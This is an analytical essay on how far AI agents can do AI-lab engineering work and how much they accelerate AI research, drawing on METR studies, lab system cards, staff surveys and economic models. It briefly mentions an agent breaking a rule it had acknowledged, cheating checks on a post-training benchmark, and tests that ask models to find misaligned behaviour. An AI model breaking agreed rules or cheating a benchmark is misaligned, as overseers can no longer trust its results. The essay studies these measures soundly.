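The gap between a written test and the standard people apply is easier to see in software projects. In open-source projects, maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept into the shared code. In its latest study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written code, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, without knowing who or what had written them. METR's own staff had done the reviews in an earlier study.

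The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this as the baseline:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of AI changes accepted / 0.68

For example, if maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted rate was 50 percent. The adjusted rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

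Some of those changes had bugs or broke other parts of the program, and these failures have little to do with unwritten knowledge. Others worked but were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions. Newer models followed conventions better. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by writing working but poor-quality code where the older model had failed outright, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality.

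If maintainers reject a third of what their own projects once accepted, as the human baseline suggests, then part of the standard depends on who is reviewing and when. Neither an agent nor a new engineer can learn that part from a rulebook.

Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and agents could not revise their code after a review, whereas people usually revise theirs. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Newer models have been improving on FrontierCode, a harder test that the software company Cognition published in June 2026. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building its tasks and writing down what they would require before merging a change. On the hardest tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent, according to Anthropic's figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable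 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*.

In practice, people accept a lot of AI-written code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5 percent of the changes it studied, in which agents reorganized existing code. Reorganizing code is a narrower kind of work than METR studied, and a merge doesn't guarantee quality. Some of the merged changes triggered security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

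A lab's own code could be harder for an agent than these projects, whose code and past discussions are public and may be in the agent's training data. But a lab can train a model on its private code, or at least let the model read it.

### What Anthropic's engineers kept

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, and interviewed 53 of them, about which work they gave to AI (Anthropic, 2025). They reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of it.

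The engineers handed Claude work that was easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or dull. They kept high-level planning, and design decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organization. One engineer said the biggest obstacle was probably the "cold start problem". This engineer knew a lot about how the team's code worked that Claude didn't, and found it quicker to do the task than to explain it all. Another, who worked on security, recalled that Claude had made a proposal that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like one from a talented junior engineer, and that it took experience to see what was wrong with it.

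Staff also said they now asked Claude many of the questions they used to ask colleagues, and one missed having junior people come by. If a lab's unwritten knowledge spreads through such conversations, heavy use of AI may mean that new engineers learn less of it and that it also stays out of the records.

The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, and the division of work between engineers and AI was already changing. The share of Claude Code use that went to designing or planning code had risen from 1 to 10 percent in six months. By September 2026, at least one employee had stopped writing code, and Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, by its own rating. Neither fact shows who now supplies the organizational knowledge. An engineer who writes no code may still spend the day giving agents information they can't find themselves.

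Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. By three AI models' estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The project accepted this work, but here too, a person who knew the project may have brought it up to standard.

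Agents can do far more when they build a project from scratch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. This was a much bigger job than anything in ARE-bench, but the agents didn't have to follow earlier decisions or avoid breaking colleagues' code.

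### Longer context, search and memory

Agents may lack this knowledge only because nobody has given it to them. A model that can process more text at once, search a company's messages and retain information from past work might soon hold more information about a lab than any employee. Ho made a version of this argument after his article experiment, asking whether it could really be so hard to give AI the context about his preferences and Epoch's outlook.

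An agent with memory would save engineers from explaining the same background for every task. Suppose a task takes an engineer an hour, explaining the background to an agent takes 50 minutes, and checking the agent's work takes 20. She saves ten minutes by doing the task herself. But if the agent remembers the background, ten similar tasks take her 250 minutes, including the first explanation, instead of the 600 she would need to do them herself. The lab can also copy the agent's notes to a thousand other agents, while every new engineer has to learn the same things again.

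Developers are building such tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how Codex keeps notes when a task involves more text than the model can handle at once, and how it can search the earlier text. This should help with some failures. For example, an agent in PostTrainBench broke a rule hours after acknowledging it, and the rule may have dropped out of its context. But this is a developer's description of its own product, and it doesn't show how much these features help agents in a real workplace.

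ARE-bench gives some reason for doubt. Its summaries give models the relevant decisions, as a very good memory would, but most models still broke some of those decisions. Reading more didn't clearly help either. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 57 percent of the tasks and the small Qwen3.8-27B on 26 percent, though both held about the same amount of text in context at their peak, a little over 100,000 tokens. This compares different models, so a single model might still improve if it had more to read.

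A larger memory also holds more outdated information. In the filter example, an agent that found last year's decision but missed the later rewrite would be confidently wrong, perhaps more so than an agent that had found nothing. Engineers make this mistake too, but they may have heard about the rewrite from a colleague in conversation.

Agents leave more complete records than people do. An engineer who finds a fix on the sixth try may write down only that one, whereas an agent's log can contain all six attempts and their error messages. As agents do more of a lab's work, more of its failed attempts will be recorded where other agents can search them. The reasons people give one another in meetings will still be missing unless somebody records them.

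A lab could find out how much its archive helps an agent by giving the agent the same requests with and without the archive, and having engineers who know the projects judge the results. To see whether the agent learns by doing, the lab would also have to give it the engineers' comments and test it on new requests a month later.

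## What labs' private tests and internal records show

OpenAI and Anthropic build some of their private tests from their own records, which include many of their engineers' sessions with agents and bugs that delayed real experiments for days. They publish scores mainly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They also publish figures from their records, such as the share of code that AI writes. But the companies choose the tasks and decide what to publish, and they sometimes use their own models to grade the results.

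### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's safety policy sets capability levels at which it takes extra precautions, and AI self-improvement is one of the capabilities it tracks. Two of its older tests were OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which asked models about past bottlenecks in OpenAI's research, and Monorepo-Bench, which used tasks from the company's internal code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company replaced both. Models were nearing the top score on Monorepo-Bench, and OpenAI found that nobody could solve some of the bottleneck questions under the test's conditions, which made the overall results hard to interpret.

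If eight of the 20 questions on a test can't be solved, a model that answers nine correctly scores 45 percent, even though it has solved three-quarters of the solvable ones.

The current suite, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, has five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments | Share of bugs solved (grader not stated) |
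| KernelGen 1P | Write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and speed tests |
| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one chip | Training time needed to reach a target |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Post-train a small open model in five hours | Benchmark scores, with a language model checking for cheating |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems | Rank among a set of strong reference solutions |

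The debugging test comes closest to a research engineer's daily work. Each bug had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. Because the test has so few bugs, a model with this score might solve anywhere from 63 to 88 percent of similar ones.

The score could also overstate how much time Astra would save. If the 32 bugs it solved had each taken a researcher four hours, and the nine it missed had each taken 24 working hours, the solved bugs would account for 128 of the 344 hours spent debugging, or 37 percent. Astra would save much more time if it missed bugs that were quick to fix as often as those that took days.

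In six of the tasks, the model must rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training environments without being told what to look for. Engineers often have to notice such problems on their own. For ordinary bugs, the model is presumably at least told that something is broken.

OpenAI expects models to get good at debugging relatively early, because debugging takes a lot of searching through information but no new infrastructure. So a high score on this test is weaker evidence about the rest of the job. The score was also below the level at which OpenAI would suspect "High" capability in self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models had reached that level in July either.

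The other four tests look much like public benchmarks. PostTrainBench Lite is a cut-down version of the benchmark by Rank and colleagues, with half the time and four of the seven target tests. The four target tests cover mathematics, coding and tool use, where a program can check the answers. OpenAI left out creative writing, on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had done far worse than the developer of the model it was training. A trained model gets the full score if it matches the developer's version, so the test doesn't measure improvement beyond that level.

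Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the NanoGPT test, but OpenAI notes that tuning a small training script does not show that a model can design, derisk and operate a frontier-scale training run.

OpenAI also reports private tests of more ordinary technical work. At Astra's launch, it reported that the model scored 63.9 percent on internal database migration tasks, compared with 42.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9 percent and Sol 30.5 percent. Astra still failed more than a third of the migrations and more than half of the data science tasks. Including a rival's model makes these results more useful than most private scores, but OpenAI chose the tasks, and a lab that builds a test from its own systems may also have trained its models on similar work.

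### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic gives every new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The result depends on the code's running time and a fixed set of correctness checks. In its June essay, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

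Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real-world training speedup, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Experts have already worked for years on the code that a lab uses for its largest runs, so that code probably leaves much less room.

The choice of scale also affects how impressive such results look. In its NanoGPT test, OpenAI scores the fraction of the original training time that a model saves:

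score = (t₀ − t) / t₀

where t₀ is the time the starting code takes and t is the time after the model's changes. The next table puts Anthropic's results on this scale, along with the best human solution to OpenAI's test.

| Result | Speedup | Time for a script that took an hour | Score on OpenAI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3× | 20 minutes | 67% |
| Best human solution, OpenAI's test | 3.6× | 17 minutes | 72% |
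| Skilled person, Anthropic's test | 4× | 15 minutes | 75% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52× | 69 seconds | 98% |

The two companies start from different code, so the table can't show whether OpenAI's best human solution is better or worse than Anthropic's. It does show that the same improvement can look like a factor of 13 or like 23 percentage points. The factor is more useful to a lab that wants to run the script thousands of times. For an engineer who needs it once, the human solution already saves 45 minutes, and Mythos Preview's saves another 14.

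Anthropic's other main measure uses engineers' real sessions with Claude Code. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks include problems such as the crashing training jobs that Claude traced to a debugging setting.

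The measure has an advantage over any benchmark, since nobody simplified the tasks to make them gradable. But its results depend on how closely engineers check the work. Suppose that Claude makes a mistake in 40 percent of sessions, and engineers catch and correct nine out of ten of them. If the judge relies on those corrections, it counts 64 percent of sessions as successes. If engineers come to trust Claude and catch only half of the mistakes, the measured success rate rises to 80 percent with no improvement in Claude's work.

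The judge can probably spot some of the uncorrected mistakes, but it is also a Claude model and may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. It also can't see whether a colleague later finds problems in the code or the result turns out to be wrong. Anthropic adds that changes in the workload can move the figures in the short term. A rise from 26 to 76 percent is so large that Claude must have improved a lot, but the exact level is less reliable. By the judge's count, Claude still did not clearly succeed unaided in about a quarter of these sessions.

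Anthropic has firmer evidence about its automated code reviewer, because it could compare the reviewer's findings with known bugs. It had Claude review past changes to its code and found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let all of those bugs through. Judging whether Claude could replace a human reviewer would also require knowing how many false alarms it raised and which bugs people catch that Claude would miss.

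In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. It considered the model about as capable at AI research and development as Claude Mythos 5. By August, Anthropic had few tests left that could support such a judgment. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, and that it was less confident than before in rating the risk from automated research as low. With few useful tests, a lab has to rely more on its records and on what its staff report.

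### Who writes the code and leads the work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90 percent or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is conservative, because Anthropic can't identify all of Claude's lines and some of the remaining code comes from other programs.

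The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This growth makes Claude's share of the code a poor measure of replacement. If an engineer merged one unit of code a day in 2024, she merged eight in 2026. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those eight, 1.6 units came from other sources, so people could have written more code than before. The remainder would fall below the 2024 level only if Claude's share passed 87.5 percent. Anthropic's engineers almost certainly write much less code by hand than they used to, since some have stopped altogether, but Claude's share alone doesn't show this.

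Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Code output has also risen elsewhere. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, but few people would conclude that programmers had become 14 times as productive. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, though colleagues dispute his assumptions.

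Code quality matters because bad code would create more work for engineers later. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026, although they don't all agree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company still said Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August 2026 covers more than code. It is also harder to check, because Claude models did the rating and had to tell close direction by a person (level 3 on Epoch AI's scale) from mere supervision (level 4). Suppose that Claude really led 15 percent of the work, and the rating model wrongly promoted 13 percent of the rest. The estimate would come out at

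0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13 = 0.26

Mistakes in the other direction would have hidden some of the work that Claude led. If the error rates stay about the same from month to month, the trend is more reliable than the level. But the error rates could change if the rating model is replaced or engineers write their requests differently.

thezvi quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that extends these figures to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the tasks Claude doesn't yet lead will pass to it as quickly as the earlier ones did. Engineers probably handed over the easiest work first, which would make the later part slower.

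### What employees report

Employees can estimate what they would have done without AI, which the records can't show. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in later informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said they produced about 12 times as much on average. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

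Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than four, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times faster overall and about 1.75 times faster in research engineering. Its author also thinks that reasonably informed employees who have considered the matter in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

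One problem is that "more productive" can mean several things. An engineer might use AI to build five monitoring dashboards in the time she would have needed for one. She has produced five times as much, but if each of the extra four dashboards is worth only a tenth as much as the first, her work is worth only 1.4 times as much. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking only about projects people would have worked on regardless, but a hurried respondent may miss that condition.

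In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. Participants put this multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their answers were broadly consistent with one another, and METR found anomalies serious enough to justify removal in only 3 percent of them. But consistent answers can still all err in the same direction, and METR gives tentative reasons to think these are too high.

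Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also dismissed the October Slack polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little effort and an improvement in one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### METR's trial with developers

METR tested people's estimates directly in 2025. It asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Without randomization, developers would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and the comparison would partly measure the difference between tasks.

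Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers knew their projects well and had just finished the tasks, yet they estimated that AI had cut their time by about 20 percent.

As a rough guide to the size of such errors, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, and they thought it had taken 80, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same factor would reduce an uplift of 4 to about 2.7. But there is no good reason to expect the same factor for different people using far better models, and the error could be smaller now that the effect is large enough to notice.

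A larger METR experiment, begun in August 2025, did not find the slowdown seen in its first study. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less among the 47 new developers (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

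METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand, and AI reduces that time by 10 percent. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the work from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a reduction from 40 hours to 36.

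The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. The task times became less meaningful because people who used several agents at once worked on something else while they waited. One developer completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. It has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. A lab could run such an experiment on its own staff, but it would have to make some of its most expensive employees work without AI while its rivals kept using it.

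### A survey that pointed the other way

Surveys can understate what AI does as well as overstate it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. It criticized the small sample, the survey's framing, and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

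These details matter even in a simple hypothetical survey, where a lab asks 20 employees whether its model could replace a junior colleague and nobody says yes. If the 20 are a random sample, as many as 14 percent of all staff could still think the model can. Because the question is yes-or-no, the answers also wouldn't change as the model went from doing a fifth of the colleague's work to doing four-fifths of it. The lab would want a warning well before the model could do nearly the whole job.

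METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence outside the original report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on material the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended larger surveys with finer-grained answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that might give earlier warning.

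### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined more of this material itself between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when it investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

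According to the passages that thezvi quotes from the report, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys by team, and records of how much Anthropic spent on running its agents. It also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of subjects, excluding the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring this acceleration collected much of the data and gave feedback. Their help surely made the work better informed, but METR called this pipeline of information "relatively narrow". Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests.

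METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

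The estimated acceleration depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 before METR included the newest models. The unreleased models make it much less plausible that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. thezvi was always skeptical of that reading but considers it valid for the public data alone.

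METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up because its training compute grew faster. It credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though Infobae stresses that this figure is very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If r is the acceleration and s is the share due to AI, then without AI's contribution the rate would have been

1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)

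times the earlier one. Dividing r by this gives a rough estimate of how much faster AI makes the work, as the next table does for s = 0.8.

| Acceleration since the earlier period | Without AI's contribution | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 |

These estimates assume that AI didn't help at all in the earlier period. Since engineers were already using it then, the true speedup compared with having no AI is probably somewhat higher.

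The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets the threshold for a "dramatic" acceleration caused by AI at a factor of two. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central figures don't clearly contradict this, because they compare one period with another. But their uncertainty range includes a doubling due to AI, and METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, from her reading of the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

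METR says in the German version of its report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. It says it may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. Like the benchmarks it combines, the index provides little evidence of whether models are getting better at choosing goals.

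Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on commercial and safety grounds.

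METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say whether they depended on removed material, and it said that they did. The evidence seems to have changed the team's mind, which is somewhat reassuring, since thezvi reports that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. But METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together.

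METR's interviews are better evidence than its index of whether AI can replace lab engineers. In the interviews, staff described AI mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The employees who said AI made them 12 times as productive were therefore mostly describing work they still directed.

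## Whether the remaining human tasks limit the whole

The work that engineers still do could limit how fast a lab works, even if it becomes a small share of the total. Suppose a project takes an engineer 100 hours, and an agent can do 60 hours of that work ten times as fast. The project now takes 40 + 6 = 46 hours, which is only 2.2 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If a share f of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

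1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − f). If f is 26 percent, the whole can go at most 1.35 times faster. At 90 percent the limit is 10 times, and at 99 percent it is 100 times. So automating the first quarter of the work achieves little by itself, while going from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit tenfold.

The limit of 1.35 comes from using the 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads as f. This treats the 26 percent as a share of the hours that the work took before AI, and assumes that this share now takes no time. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads. If supervision took a quarter of the hours that this work once took, and AI helped with nothing else, research and development as a whole would go only 1.24 times faster.

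AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If Claude did its 26 percent ten times as fast and doubled the speed of another 50 percent, the whole would go 1.9 times as fast, well above the supposed limit. Claude also leads some work that nobody would have done without it, such as its 800 fixes to API errors. That work raises Claude's share without saving engineers any hours.

### Ways around the law

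Amdahl's law describes a fixed job, in which every task stays necessary and the tasks that AI doesn't speed up take as long as before, but labs can change the job.

Labs can move people to the tasks that remain. If six engineers spend six months building a system and two others then spend four months evaluating it, the project takes ten months. If AI makes the building instantaneous, the project takes four months, which is 2.5 times faster. The six builders are then free to join the evaluation. If the work divides evenly, eight people finish it in one month, which makes the project ten times faster than it was originally. This works only if the builders are good at evaluation and the evaluation can be split up.

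A lab can also drop tasks that only people needed, like the memos in Epoch AI's example. When people do very little of the work, dropping even a small task raises the limit on the speedup a lot. If people still do 10 percent of the original work, split evenly between judging results and writing such memos, dropping the memos raises the limit from 10 times to 20.

Running many cheap trials can sometimes replace a scarce skill. Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. Suppose one in five of an experienced engineer's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. If each test costs $100, the engineer spends about $500 per success and the agent $5,000, and the difference may be less than the cost of the engineer's time. If each test costs $48,000, as did the 126-run comparison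 of two data mixtures, the engineer spends $240,000 per success and the agent $2.4 million. The agent also needs a reliable way to tell which of its 50 ideas worked.

In the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant notes that an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs. The participant still thinks the slowest step can hold back the whole process.

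### Complements and substitutes

How much the remaining human tasks matter depends on whether more automated work can make up for a shortage of human work. Left and right shoes are perfect complements, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Butter and margarine are close to perfect substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for perfect complements and grows without limit as goods approach perfect substitutes.

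Suppose that research needs code and judgment in equal measure, and that a lab starts with one unit of each. With a units of code and b units of judgment, a common formula for its output is

Y = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The next table shows what happens if AI multiplies the code and leaves the judgment unchanged.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 8 times the code | Output with 1,000 times the code |
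|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 266 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 4.5 | 500 |

If σ is below 1, more code cannot raise output past a certain ceiling. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2, and eight times the code gets the lab most of the way there. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, although each further unit of code may add less. So even if judgment is the scarce input, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, how much it limits output depends heavily on how well code and experiments can substitute for it.

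Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a similar model for the many tasks that make up AI research. If AI can do a share α of them in unlimited amounts and people concentrate on the others, research output can rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what people would produce alone. When σ is zero, this is the limit from Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61 in his calculations.

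| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ is 0 | Limit if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 2.2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The last column is not a forecast, because a lab has a limited number of chips on which to run agents. In 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, how quickly labs get more AI research work out of each chip limited runaway progress more than how quickly AI learns to do more of the tasks. But the table does show how much depends on σ, which is hard to measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly those tasks might constrain progress.

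### From eight times the code to faster research

In July 2026, Kwa used this kind of model to estimate uplift at Anthropic, where code output per person had risen eightfold. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that AI sped up nothing except coding, and that a line of code was worth as much as it used to be. He also assumed that researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done. If σ between code and other work is 1, uplift is

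U = M^β

where M is the rise in code output and β is the share of time that went into coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is 2.8.

The answer barely changes with σ, as this selection from Kwa's results shows:

| Elasticity σ | Rise in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
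| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers who can code faster spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code in that reduced time, they would need AI to make them enormously faster, and they would have much more time for other work. If the two are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so a much smaller gain per hour explains the same output. The estimates for the two cases agree closely partly by luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output rises about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

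The data don't fit a model in which coding and the rest of research are perfect complements, needed in fixed proportion. Even infinitely fast coding would free only half of a researcher's time. Researchers could then do twice as much of their other work, which would need only twice as much code. So either Amdahl's law in its strict form doesn't apply to these researchers, or they are writing a lot of code that their research doesn't need.

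The share of time spent on coding affects the estimate much more than σ does. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median answer of the people he asked, and he is quite unsure of it. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if the share is 30 percent and 4.3 if it is 70 percent. His estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. It rises to 3.2 if AI also makes the other work 1.3 times faster.

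Most objections concern the code itself. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (range 1.2 to 2.6). If AI pads Anthropic's code as much, the real rise is 4.4 times and uplift is about 2. Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, so padding can't explain much of the rise since then.

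Researchers may also be writing code of little value. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check, which they would never have done by hand. The model allows for extra code being worth less, but it assumes that people stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere, and they may not stop if coding with AI is fun.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. Rush says the real rise is closer to 2.5 times if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value. With that figure, Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 1.6, about the same as Redwood Research's guess. Kwa still thinks uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Both are guessing at the code's quality, which Anthropic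 could measure.

### Scarce computing power

A lab whose researchers work 2.5 times faster doesn't improve its models 2.5 times faster, because research also needs chips to run experiments. Suppose a team can prepare eight experiments a week and its chips can run ten. If AI triples the team's speed, it can prepare 24, but the chips can still run only ten, so the team completes 1.25 times as many as before. It can use the rest of its time to choose better experiments or design ones that need less computing.

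*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Most researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run.

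Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of research as a whole:

speedup = U^0.55 × C^0.45

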